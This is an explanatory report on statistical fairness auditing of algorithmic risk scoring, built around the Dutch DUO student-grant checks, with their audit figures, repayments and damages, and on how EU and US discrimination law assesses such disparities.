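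The auditor should run all of these checks on the data used for clustering, before looking at the held-out outcomes. The random split also needs care, because trying ten splits and reporting the best one amounts to another search. *Cross-fitting* holds out each part of the data in turn, which recovers some of the precision lost by splitting. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses cross-fitting to compare a classifier's outputs with real outcomes, but its proof of validity requires the learning step to be stable. Clustering often isn't stable, and each round may produce different clusters, so the auditor can't simply add up the results.

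Stability alone is weak evidence that a cluster is real. If ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, k-means with two clusters will put the boundary close to 45 every time, even though there are no natural age groups. A cluster can also reappear in every run when its outcomes are no different from everyone else's.

### The size of the disparity, and what a missing flag means

An auditor should report each disparity with its confidence interval and the number of people affected. The auditor should measure the disparity in the held-out data, because it tends to be too large in the data that produced the flag. The interval matters most for small clusters. The OECD's catalogue describes a flagged cluster of 249 users in a test of a disinformation classifier. For a group of that size, a rate of around 10% has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points.

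Intervals also guard against the opposite error of treating the absence of a flag as evidence of fairness. Suppose the program visits a group of 200 claimants at a rate of 16%, twice the rate for everyone else. If 40 of them are in the held-out data and the auditor tests five clusters with the Bonferroni correction, the test will miss the disparity about 70% of the time, even if the clustering has isolated the group perfectly. If the observed rates inside and outside that cluster were both 8%, the interval would still extend about 8 points in each direction, so the auditor could conclude only that there are too few data to tell.

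*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also favours confidence intervals for small groups, and warns that extremely small ones bring their own statistical uncertainty. Sometimes there is too little data for any analysis to help. In *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, Balashankar and Lees (2019) studied how much data a simple model needs before anyone can claim that it is fair to each subgroup. Their German credit data contained no single women. Of the four groups they could study, separated men needed the second-most data, but there were only 50 of them. They recommend collecting more data on such groups, and human intervention where that is not feasible. In the benefits office, officials could read the files of all 200 people in the small cluster.

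### Certifying some groups and flagging others

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) separates two tasks. *Certifying* a group means establishing that its disparity is within a stated limit, and *flagging* a group means establishing that its disparity exceeds a limit. A group with too little data may be neither certified nor flagged. Reporting this is more informative than listing only the flags, which lets readers assume that every unflagged group is fine.

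For certification, an auditor calculates limits on the disparities of many groups at once, with a stated probability that all the limits hold. The auditor uses the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the audit data with replacement, and finds the largest error across all the groups in each sample, after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of those largest errors sets the margins for the limits.

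Because the guarantee covers every group in the collection, the auditor can look at the data before choosing which group to report. The auditor does not need to split the sample, provided they fixed the collection in advance, for example as all combinations of age band and postcode. Covering every group makes the margins wider, especially for small groups.

The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In one simulation, limits that should have held 90% of the time held 84% with 100 records and 88% with 1,600. Certification also needs a lot of data. In the same simulation, the method could certify only 15% of the groups that met a given standard when it had 100 records, and 74% when it had 1,600.

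For flagging, Cherian and Candès limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false, which is a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni's. They argue that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. That argument is sensible if a flag leads only to a careful review, but less convincing if the organisation publishes flags or changes its rules because of them.

Their method uses the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit. With five clusters and a 5% rate, the limits rise from 1% to 5%:

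| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The procedure finds the lowest row whose p-value is within its limit, then flags that cluster and every cluster above it. Here it flags three clusters, while Bonferroni flags one. If the program decided by lottery, every flag would be false, so the guarantee would mean that at most 5% of audits produced any flag.

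Cherian and Candès applied this to records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, comparing groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged a group only if the evidence showed that its false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average, which kept out trivial differences. They allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, it traced the disparity to the younger ones, which a comparison by race alone would not have shown.

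The same records supported a certificate on another metric. Cherian and Candès could state with 90% confidence that, among defendants labelled high risk, Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. This supports the claim by the tool's makers that a high-risk label was no less accurate for Black defendants. Because a group can pass on one metric and fail on another, every certificate has to include the metric it covers.

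When there are too many possible groups to list, Cherian and Candès suggest using one part of the data to find a limited number of groups and the other part to flag them. An auditor can use frozen clusters as those groups. The results then need converting, because their method compares each group with the overall average instead of with everyone outside the group. The office's cluster of 800 is 20.2 points above the overall visit rate of 9.8%, but 22 points above the rate for everyone else. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) controls the same share of false flags but calculates the p-values differently. It can also test whether a group's disparity differs from a chosen level in either direction.

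## What clustering found in the Dutch student grant checks

In 2024, auditors measured how a Dutch system for checking student grants treated students of different origins. Auditors also clustered the same students without using their origin, so we can see how much of the disparity the clusters revealed.

The agency DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO looked for them in four steps, as the education minister explained to parliament in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024):

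1. A rule gave every grant holder risk points based on their type of education, their age and their distance from their parents.
2. DUO staff went through the resulting list and decided whom to check.
3. A contractor visited students' homes or questioned their neighbours.
4. DUO read the contractor's report and decided whether the student was entitled to the grant. If not, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

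The audits examined whether this process treated students with a *non-European migration background* differently. These students were born outside Europe or have at least one parent who was. A student whose grandparents migrated counts as Dutch, so the measure is not the same as ethnicity.

### How the rule scored students

Holstege and colleagues published the scoring tables. The score was

education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment).

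The education factor was 1.2 for vocational levels 1 and 2, 1.1 for vocational levels 3 and 4, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points ranged from 5 for students aged 25 to 50 who lived more than 50 km from their parents to 120 for students aged 15 to 18 who had the same postcode as their parents but a different house number. The adjustment could add as many as 30 points for students over 20, depending on how long they had lived away and on mismatches between DUO's records of their age and the municipality's.

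Two students with no adjustment could get very different scores:

| | Vocational student | University student |
|---|---|---|
| Education factor | 1.2 (level 1–2) | 0.8 |
| Age | 18 | 22 |
| Distance from parents | 1.5 km | 30 km |
| Points for age and distance | 95 | 20 |
| Score | 1.2 × 95 = 114 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |
| Risk category | Very high | Very low |

A score of 80 or more meant very high risk, and 60 to 79 meant high risk. The audits count both as "high risk".

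Education alone could change a student's risk category. A 21-year-old living 3 km from their parents got 65 points for age and distance. Their final score was 78 at vocational level 1–2 or 65 in higher professional education, both high risk, but 52 at university, which was medium risk.

Distance mattered even more. Everyone who shared a postcode with their parents scored at least 64, while anyone living more than 20 km away scored below 60, even with the largest adjustment. Without the adjustment, the rule labelled everyone high risk in 80 of the 160 possible combinations of education, age and distance, and no one in the rest.

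### What the supervised audit measured

In June 2023, journalists reported that lawyers had told them about 376 students they were defending against DUO, 367 of whom had a migration background. DUO then commissioned Algorithm Audit to investigate. Its first report, in early 2024, had no data on students' origin. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied group totals in May, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) presents the results.

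The main analysis covers everyone who held the grant on 1 February 2014. The share of students with a non-European background changed sharply from one step to the next:

| Group in 2014 | Students | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All grant holders | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Labelled high risk by the rule | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Picked by staff for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
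| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The rule was 2.0 times as likely to label students with a non-European background high risk as students of Dutch origin. Education level and distance from parents were the main proxies for background. At vocational levels 1 and 2, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was over 42% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 km away. Age partly offset the effect of these two proxies, because 43.2% of students aged 25 to 50 had a non-European background and the rule gave older students fewer points.

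Most of the disparity in checks arose after the rule produced its scores. Overall, staff picked students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Among students with a high-risk label, the ratio was still 5.5, and among those with a low-risk label it was 1.8. At this stage, investigators looked at students' social media and at who else lived at the address, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It pointed to working instructions, which exempted student houses from visits and told staff to consider whether a student was registered with relatives. It did not investigate how much each instruction contributed.

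Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse. Yet, based on the table, DUO found misuse in a larger share of its visits to these students, about 1,070 of 1,780 (60%), compared with 170 of 1,030 visits to others (17%). Algorithm Audit attributes the many findings of misuse largely to excessive checking of this group. Extra checks would explain a larger number of findings, but not a larger share of visits that find misuse. Misuse may have been more common in the group, staff may have picked these students on stronger signs of misuse, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. The data are not enough to tell which of these explanations are right, because outcomes exist mainly for students whom staff chose to check, and the random samples were too small.

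### The three clusters

Holstege and colleagues then tested what an auditor could have found without the data on origin. After excluding students the rule had not scored, they had 214,599 records and held out 20% for testing. They clustered on the rule's three inputs and compared how often the rule had labelled students high risk across clusters.

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
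|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Middle | 123,203 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| Flagged | 35,042 | Vocational students living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The held-out data confirmed the differences. The rule labelled 49.5% of students in the flagged cluster as high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else, a disparity of 35.5 percentage points.

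The disparity is large, but the clusters show the rule only roughly. They follow education more closely than distance, even though distance had more influence on the score. For example, the rule labelled all 19- and 20-year-old vocational students at levels 3 and 4 high risk if they lived within 10 km of their parents, and none of them if they lived further away. A rate of 50% in the flagged cluster is an average over combinations of education, age and distance like these, nearly all of which have a rate of either 0% or 100%.

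The cluster's age profile is misleading too. Students aged 15 to 18 and 25 to 50 were both over-represented in it, but being over 25 did not itself make a high-risk label more likely. At any given distance, the rule gave that age group the fewest points. Older students are probably in the cluster because many of them were in vocational education.

The settings also affected which students were in the flagged cluster. In an appendix to its 2024 audit, Algorithm Audit had clustered the same 214,599 students with a minimum cluster size of 25,000. That run also produced three clusters, with high-risk rates of 3%, 21% and 53%. But its flagged cluster had 27,196 students, all at vocational levels 3 and 4. It included nobody from levels 1 and 2, who had the highest education factor and by far the highest share of students with a non-European background. Anyone who used that run to decide whom to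 investigate would have started with the wrong group of vocational students.

### How the auditors estimated origin

Statistics Netherlands counted how many students in each combination of education, age and distance had a non-European background. It released only the totals, so the auditors never learned the origin of individual students. It also rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

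Four types of education, five age bands and eight known distance bands make 160 combinations. Students with the same combination look identical to the clustering algorithm, so they always end up in the same cluster. The estimated share for a cluster is therefore a weighted average:

sum of (students in each combination × share of them with the background) ÷ students in the cluster.

Suppose a cluster contained 3,000 students from a combination where 50% had a non-European background and 1,000 from one where 10% did. The estimated share of students with a non-European background in the cluster would be (1,500 + 100) ÷ 4,000 = 40%.

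The estimate of 41% for the flagged cluster is probably close to the truth. It is closer to a count than to a statistical guess, because each combination falls entirely within one cluster. Rounding shifts each combination's total by at most five students, or 800 across all 160 combinations.

But a cluster's average does not show which members got the high-risk labels. If 41% of the cluster had a non-European background and 50% had a high-risk label, the two groups might overlap a lot or only a little. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they could not analyze this overlap precisely with aggregate data. They could have estimated it closely, though, because a student's combination almost completely determined the student's label, and they had the origin figures for every combination.

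Few other organisations could repeat this step, because Statistics Netherlands produced figures for DUO's own grant holders and not just for the general population.

### How much of the disparity the clusters captured

The estimated shares of 10%, 17% and 41% show a clear link between the clusters and migration background. The figures from Holstege and colleagues are also enough for two further calculations that are not in their paper.

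The flagged cluster contained only about 35% of the affected students, those with a non-European background. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated share of these students gives about 5,600 in the university cluster, 20,900 in the middle cluster and 14,400 in the flagged cluster, for a total of 40,900. Just over half were in the middle cluster, which looked slightly favoured because its high-risk rate was two points below that of everyone outside it.

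The other calculation gives the disparity by origin that the clusters imply. Suppose that origin made no difference within a cluster, so that every student had their cluster's average chance of a high-risk label. The rate for students with a non-European background would then be

(5,600 × 3% + 20,900 × 19% + 14,400 × 50%) ÷ 40,900 ≈ 28%.

The same calculation gives 18% for everyone else.

Totals in the Algorithm Audit addendum show that the rule labelled 37% of students with a non-European background high risk (15,400 of 41,800), compared with 16% of other students (27,400 of 172,800). Of the 42,800 students with a high-risk label, 36.0% had a non-European background, or about 15,400. Of the 171,810 with a lower score, about 15.3% did, or 26,400.

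| Scored students in 2014 | Non-European background | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the clusters alone | 28% | 18% | 10 points |
| Measured directly | 37% | 16% | 21 points |

The clusters account for less than half of the gap. Within clusters, students with a non-European background were still more likely than others to have a high-risk label, which accounts for the rest. This is probably mainly because these students tended to live closer to their parents, while the clusters separated people mostly by education.

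(The direct rates differ by a factor of 2.3, not the published 2.0, because the published figure counts the unscored students as not high risk and uses only students of Dutch origin for comparison.)

### The 2019 replication

Holstege and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2019 data, which covered 38,976 people scored by the rule. By then, the grant was open only to vocational students and some higher education students who had started receiving it before 2015. The procedure returned two clusters instead of three. In one cluster, the rule labelled 46% of members high risk, and an estimated 36% of members had a non-European background. In the other, these figures were 17% and an estimated 14%.

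The appendix misstates a difference in the test results. It gives the held-out high-risk rates as 17.29% inside the lower-risk cluster and 46.34% outside it, but prints the difference as −22.19 percentage points instead of −29.05. The printed number matches the difference for the university cluster in 2014, so someone probably copied it from that table. The mistake makes the disparity look smaller than it was but does not change the conclusion.

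The replication was also less informative than the 2014 result because the flagged cluster contained 5,731 of the 7,796 held-out students, or 74%. A reviewer would learn only that most students were at higher risk than a minority of older students in higher professional education, which gives little guidance on where to look. By the same calculation as before, the clusters imply high-risk rates of about 43% for students with a non-European background and 37% for everyone else, compared with 48% and 34% in the supervised audit.

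Algorithm Audit reports that in 2019, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the ratio counts 11,260 students without a score as "not high risk", and about 71% of them had a non-European background. The rule could not score a student if neither parent's address was known, which was common among refugees and other migrants. The ratio is correct for scored and unscored students together, but it hides the disparity among those who did get a score. Staff still picked students with a non-European background for a check 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

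### How convincing the validation is

Holstege and colleagues conclude that the tool identified clusters that correspond to students the rule treated unequally. This is broadly true, but the test was easy.

The clusters used the same three features as the rule, so large differences in high-risk labels were almost inevitable, and such flags are trivial in the sense of the previous section. Anyone with the scoring table could see that the rule penalised vocational students and students living near their parents. The more interesting finding, that these students also had a non-European background more often, came entirely from Statistics Netherlands. Without its figures, a reviewer would have known only that the rule penalised vocational students who lived near their parents. Someone familiar with Dutch education might have suspected a link with migration, but could just as easily have suspected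 a link with parents' income.

The auditors also knew about the disparity before they ran the clustering. The government had acknowledged indirect discrimination in March 2024, and the supervised audit had measured it by May. Algorithm Audit carried out that audit, develops the clustering tool and employed or contracted all seven researchers on the paper. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers published their code and methods. But a harder test would give the tool to people who did not know whether there was a disparity. It would also include some systems without one, because a single case where the clusters matched a known disparity cannot show how often the tool produces clusters that don't match a real one.

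The choice of bias metric also limited what the tool could find. A high-risk label was only the first step towards a visit. Staff then selected students using working instructions that drew on information outside the three features. Clustering on the labels could not detect the disparity that this selection added. An auditor could have used "picked for a check" as the metric instead, but only 1.1% of students were picked, so the procedure would have had far fewer positive cases to work with.

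The best argument for the tool is that DUO could have used it in 2012. DUO had every student's education, age, distance and risk label from the start, so it could have clustered students without any sensitive data. The result would have given DUO a reason to ask Statistics Netherlands about the origin of vocational students living near their parents. A table of high-risk rates for all 160 combinations would have given it the same reason and let it ask a more precise question.

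Probably neither would have changed much. In a 2024 letter, the minister acknowledged that the ministry and DUO had not acted adequately on earlier signals of possible harm. They had also failed to evaluate the selection process properly.

### The apology, the repayments and the damages

The official response began before anyone had the data on origin, and it did not depend on the clusters. DUO stopped using the rule in June 2023, when the news reports appeared, and switched to random checks. The ministry hired the consultancy PwC, which found it plausible that applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin got more checks than the risk profile would predict. On 1 March 2024, the minister concluded from this that DUO's checks had involved indirect discrimination, and he and DUO's director-general apologised. He repeated the apology on behalf of the cabinet in a debate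 in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

The Ministerie van OCW reported that, in random samples from 2014 and 2017, age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them in the rule. Distance predicted misuse somewhat, but only within certain ranges and only for students in higher education. The rule therefore had no demonstrated basis for singling out vocational students.

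On 29 October 2024, a court in Overijssel annulled DUO's decision against one student, ruling that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection process was indirectly discriminatory. Two weeks later, a new minister announced that DUO would reverse every fine and reclaimed grant that had resulted from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. This affected about 10,000 students. The plan cost €61 million, with €47 million for the students and €14 million for administration. The money for students mostly returned what DUO had taken from them or withheld, although the plan is often called a compensation plan.

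DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that the Dutch data protection authority published its own findings on the same day, 11 November 2024. The authority concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory, which made its processing of personal data unlawful. The authority saw no objective justification for the selection criteria, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

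Repayment has been slow. The ministry paid a first €200,000 to several dozen students in early 2025, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). DUO began working through the cases in September 2025, and the ministry expects it to finish in 2028.

In April 2026, the government accepted liability for the harm as well. The minister set out a separate damages scheme in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), with an expected cost of €80 million, about half of it for administration. It covers three groups:

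| Group | Students | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, no fine or reclaimed grant | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited, with a fine or reclaimed grant | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited during trials from 2009 to 2012 | At most 4,000 | Either of the above, but only if they come forward |

The ministry planned to make its first offers after the summer of 2026, to students who had lost money, and to finish the last individual assessments by 2030.

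Some of the money will go to students who did misuse the grant. The Ministerie van OCW accepts this because it treats the evidence in every case as unlawfully obtained. The member of parliament Boomsma objected to the planned €2,000 payments in *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), while accepting that people whom DUO had wrongly accused deserved compensation.

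## When a disparity counts as discrimination in law

The education minister and a Dutch court both concluded that DUO's checks were indirectly discriminatory. That is a legal conclusion, and a disparity is only one part of it. Under EU law, a court has to answer five questions:

1. Is there a rule or practice that appears neutral?
2. Do the people it affects share a protected ground, such as ethnic origin?
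3. With whom should the court compare them?
4. Does the rule put them at a particular disadvantage compared with those people?
5. Can the organisation justify the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary to achieve it?

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) argues in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that a weakness of this test is its lack of a clear-cut rule. Applying it to the benefits office still shows where a flag helps and where it does not.

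### The first four steps at the benefits office

The neutral rule is the program that picks claimants for home visits by age, postcode and household type. The flagged cluster of 800 young people in shared homes, which is not itself a rule, indicates which part of the program to examine, but someone still has to read the program or question the officials who use it. If ethnicity were one of the inputs, this would be direct discrimination, which is lawful only where legislation explicitly allows it. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) reports that some scholars would also treat a model as directly discriminatory if it can infer a protected characteristic from other features.

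Which grounds count depends on the setting. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the EU's directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies only to employment. Everyone in the cluster is under 30, but a claimant could not use that directive to complain about age discrimination in benefits. The directive on racial and ethnic origin has a wider scope that includes social protection, so ethnic origin is the more promising ground, but the clusters contain no information about it. Suppose the office lawfully obtains that information, and half of the cluster turns out to belong to an ethnic minority, as assumed at the start.

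In *Jyske Finans*, a case about extra identity checks on some applicants for car loans, the EU's Court of Justice held that someone's country of birth does not by itself show that they belong to a particular ethnic group (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*). The student grant audits measured migration background, which also depends on country of birth, so a claim under the directive on ethnic origin would need further evidence linking migration background to ethnic origin.

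The contested rule determines who belongs in the comparison. The program covers all 10,000 claimants, so a court would compare the 1,500 minority claimants with the other 8,500. The program picked 13.9% of the minority claimants and 9.0% of the others. The auditor's 22-point disparity comes from comparing other sets of people, so it is not the figure the court needs. The data must also cover everyone the rule applies to. The Court once rejected figures on part-time work in Berlin because the rule in question applied throughout Germany.

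A claimant could instead challenge a narrower practice, the extra visits to young people who share homes in two postcodes. These visits affect 26.7% of the minority (400 of 1,500) and 4.7% of other claimants (400 of 8,500). The minority is therefore almost six times as likely to be affected, compared with 1.5 times for the program as a whole. Clustering can strengthen a case by finding such a practice, although a court might reject the narrower framing.

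Clustering can also find disparities that affect only people with a particular combination of characteristics, but the law may not recognise these as discrimination. In *Parris*, the Court refused to recognise discrimination that arose only from the combined effect of age and sexual orientation. A claim could therefore fail even if a rule disadvantaged young women from a minority, as long as it did not disadvantage women or the minority as a whole.

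There is no fixed percentage at which a disparity counts as a particular disadvantage. The Court uses phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". It has found the evidence sufficient where women made up 87% to 89% of the part-time workers affected. One of its advocates general, who advise the judges, thought 60% would probably be too little. Those figures are hard to apply to a small minority, which can be heavily over-represented without being a majority of the people affected.

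In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of each group that meet a requirement. In that case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, and the Court considered the gap too small on its face. But it said a smaller disparity could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant, and that figures should not reflect "purely fortuitous or short-term phenomena". The office's gap of 4.9 points might therefore be enough if it recurred for ten years, but not if the evidence covered only one. Held-out tests and repeated audits are useful in court for the same reason, though no level of statistical significance settles the legal question.

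### What the statistics settled in two pension cases

Bilka, a German department store chain, excluded part-time workers from its company pension. It defended itself with figures showing that women received 81.3% of its pensions but made up 72% of its staff. According to XpertHR's *Bilka-Kaufhaus GmbH v Weber von Hartz*, the Court ruled in 1986 that the exclusion was unlawful if it affected significantly more women than men, unless the employer could show that objective factors unrelated to sex justified it. This test concerned the people the rule excluded, but Bilka's figures described those who received pensions. And because pensioners are former employees, the share of women among them need not match the share among current staff.

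Isabel Elbal Moreno worked as a cleaner in Spain for four hours a week for 18 years. The state pension required 15 years of contributions, but the rules for part-time workers counted her 18 years as less than three. At that rate, she would have had to work for 100 years to qualify for a pension of €112.93 a month. In *Isabel Elbal Moreno v Instituto Nacional de la Seguridad Social (INSS)* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the Spanish court's statement that at least 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, which established that the rule affected far more women than men.

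The disparity did not settle whether the rule was justified. The Spanish government argued that the rule protected the pension system's finances. The judges replied that part-time workers had paid contributions and would in any case receive proportionately smaller pensions. Nothing in the file suggested that excluding them completely was necessary, or that no milder measure would work.

Later accounts of this case contain mistakes. Wachter and colleagues present 80% as the point at which a measure becomes discriminatory, but the judges only repeated the Spanish court's figure and set no threshold. Holstege and colleagues describe the pension as occupational, but it was part of the state system.

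The same statistic did not automatically decide the next case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Spanish legislation on the calculation of retirement pensions for part-time workers* (2019), another Spanish pension rule is unlawful only "if it is found" to disadvantage women in particular. Such figures also change. *Part-time work and retirement in Spain, towards a system without gender discrimination* (Devesa Carpio, Devesa Carpio and colleagues, 2023) puts women's share of part-time contracts at 73%.

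### Who has to prove what

The claimant must first present enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination (a *prima facie* case). The burden of proof then shifts to the organisation, which can either show that the disparity has no causal link to the protected ground or accept the disparity and justify the rule.

The claimant's evidence does not have to be statistical. In *Schnorbus*, a German state gave job applicants preference if they had done military service. Only men had to serve, so the Court needed no figures to see that the rule disadvantaged women. The disadvantage is seldom so obvious when an algorithm makes the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that indirect discrimination can stay hidden, which makes a *prima facie* case hard to establish.

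A flag gives a claimant only part of that case, because it does not connect the visits to a protected ground. Claimants may also struggle to obtain the missing data, because the Court has held that employers need not release other employees' personal data to help someone sue. However, a court can shift the burden of proof if an organisation refuses to provide relevant information. The organisation must then prove its justification, so gaps in the evidence count against it.

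### Two equal flags with different outcomes

Suppose two offices, North and South, each find a cluster of 800 claimants with a visit rate of 30%, against 8% for everyone else. Half of each cluster belongs to an ethnic minority, compared with 12% of other claimants. Both offices say they want to pay benefits correctly, which is a legitimate aim. To test their rules, each office visits 200 people chosen at random from inside its cluster and 200 chosen at random from outside it.

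| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity in visits | 22 points | 22 points |
| Misreporting inside the cluster | 48 of 200 (24%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Misreporting outside the cluster | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Cases in the cluster that a letter would also have uncovered | 9 of 48 | Not tested |
| Likely result | Justified | Not justified |

South's rule fails because it is not appropriate. It sends officials to people who are hardly more likely to misreport than anyone else, much as DUO's rule singled out vocational students without good evidence. North's rule finds far more misreporting, and the obvious milder alternative, a letter asking for a tenancy agreement, would miss most of it. If the letter had uncovered 45 of the 48 cases, North would probably lose too, because the visits would not be necessary.

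North is still likely, but not certain, to succeed, because national courts have wide discretion and a judge might give weight to the fact that 76% of people in the cluster reported correctly. Wachter and colleagues think purely economic reasons are unlikely to justify indirect discrimination, so saving travel time by visiting neighbouring postcodes would be a weak defence by itself for either office.

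The flags were identical, so the difference came entirely from evidence that clustering does not supply:

| Legal step | What clustering contributes | What else the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rule | The combination of features that goes with the most visits | The program, or an account of how officials use it |
| Protected ground | Nothing | Lawful data or other evidence on ethnic origin |
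| Comparison group | Little, because the cluster and the rest are usually the wrong groups | A legal argument about whom the rule covers |
| Particular disadvantage | A narrower practice to measure | Rates by ethnic origin, and a court's judgement of the gap |
| Justification | Nothing beyond showing which practice needs defending | True outcomes, and a test of milder alternatives |

### Would a fixed threshold be better?

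Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law cannot provide a numerical threshold for discrimination, because judges decide case by case who belongs in the comparison, which harms matter and how large a gap is too large. They consider this flexibility intentional, although developers would find a fixed threshold easier to comply with. A developer who builds a threshold into software makes these choices, but Wachter and colleagues say that only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to do so.

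They do want courts to receive consistent statistics, and propose one called *conditional demographic disparity*. It sorts people into sets that are alike in chosen respects. Within each set, it compares a protected group's share of the people with the bad outcome to its share of the people with the good outcome, and then it averages the results. At the benefits office, the minority makes up 21.3% of the people visited and 14.3% of the people not visited, a gap of 7 percentage points. Within the cluster both shares are 50%, and outside it both are 12%, so the measured disparity is zero once the auditor separates claimants by cluster.

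That zero would be reassuring only if living in a shared home in those two postcodes were a good reason for a visit. If it were not, the calculation would have hidden the disparity at issue. The statistic can inform a judge, but whoever chooses what to hold constant has already taken a position on what counts as a justification. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) also points out that there is little experimental evidence on how such measures fit the law.

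The best argument for a fixed test is that, without one, organisations can pick whichever metric suits them. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that flexibility can turn into "runaway subjectivity" of this kind. Hinsch's *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), a work of philosophy, proposes a single formal criterion for a fair procedure, which is that its predictions should be equally reliable for every demographic group. It treats questions of distributive justice separately.

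The criterion is clear, but it can support a different complaint from the one a court would hear. If clusters A and B from the earlier example were ethnic groups, the program would fail the test because a larger share of the visits to B were needless. A court comparing visit rates would start with A, whose members got visits more than twice as often. Choosing between these comparisons is a value judgement, and *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) observes that both fairness metrics and legal reasoning often leave such judgements unstated.

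US *disparate impact* law, like the EU's law on indirect discrimination, requires an employer to justify a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. The best-known numerical rule is the *four-fifths rule*, which four US federal agencies published for employment in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In *Seymour-Smith*, women's rate was 89% of men's, so the requirement would have passed the four-fifths test.

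The rule suits hiring better than inspections. At the benefits office, the good outcome is avoiding a visit, which 86.1% of the minority and 91.0% of other claimants did. The ratio of these rates is 95%, which passes easily. Even if the minority got visits at three times the rate of everyone else (27% against 9%), the office would still just pass. The agencies intended the rule as a rough guide, and it works better for deciding what to investigate than for deciding whether discrimination occurred.

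Political support for disparate impact law has weakened. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, but in April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order could not repeal the statute, so employees could still sue, but with less help from the government.

### Groups that match no protected ground

If the minority's share were the same inside and outside the flagged cluster, the 800 people would still get the extra visits, but a claim of ethnic discrimination would fail. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) calls such a group an *algorithmic group* if it does not correlate with a protected ground. Some algorithmic groups are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others are defined by patterns that nobody can interpret, such as patterns in mouse movements.

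Wachter accepts that current law does not protect them. The Court has treated the directives' lists of grounds as closed, and in *Kaltoft* it held that obesity counts only where it amounts to a disability. She bases her case for reform on the law's purpose, which is to give people access to work, credit and public services, and enough control to plan their lives. Decision criteria should therefore be stable, transparent, visibly connected to the decision and ethically acceptable. A loan applicant who loses points for scrolling too quickly through a website cannot plan around a criterion they have never heard of. Wachter argues that such a criterion is, in practice, as unchangeable as a trait they were born with. Publishing it would not be enough if they still had no control over it.

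This argument fits a group defined by a changing mixture of dozens of signals better than it fits young people in shared homes. Those young people know where they live and with whom, and the office could publish its rule. They may be unable to afford another home, but that is an ordinary lack of choice that the algorithm did not create.

Critics can object that discrimination is a narrower concept. Standard accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, limit it to *socially salient* groups, those that shape how people treat one another in important areas of life. *Mutatis Mutandis* adds that the law protects certain groups in recognition of past injustice. Dog owners have no comparable history of injustice. Wachter answers that the harm can be the same even if its origin differs, since a refused loan closes off the same opportunities.

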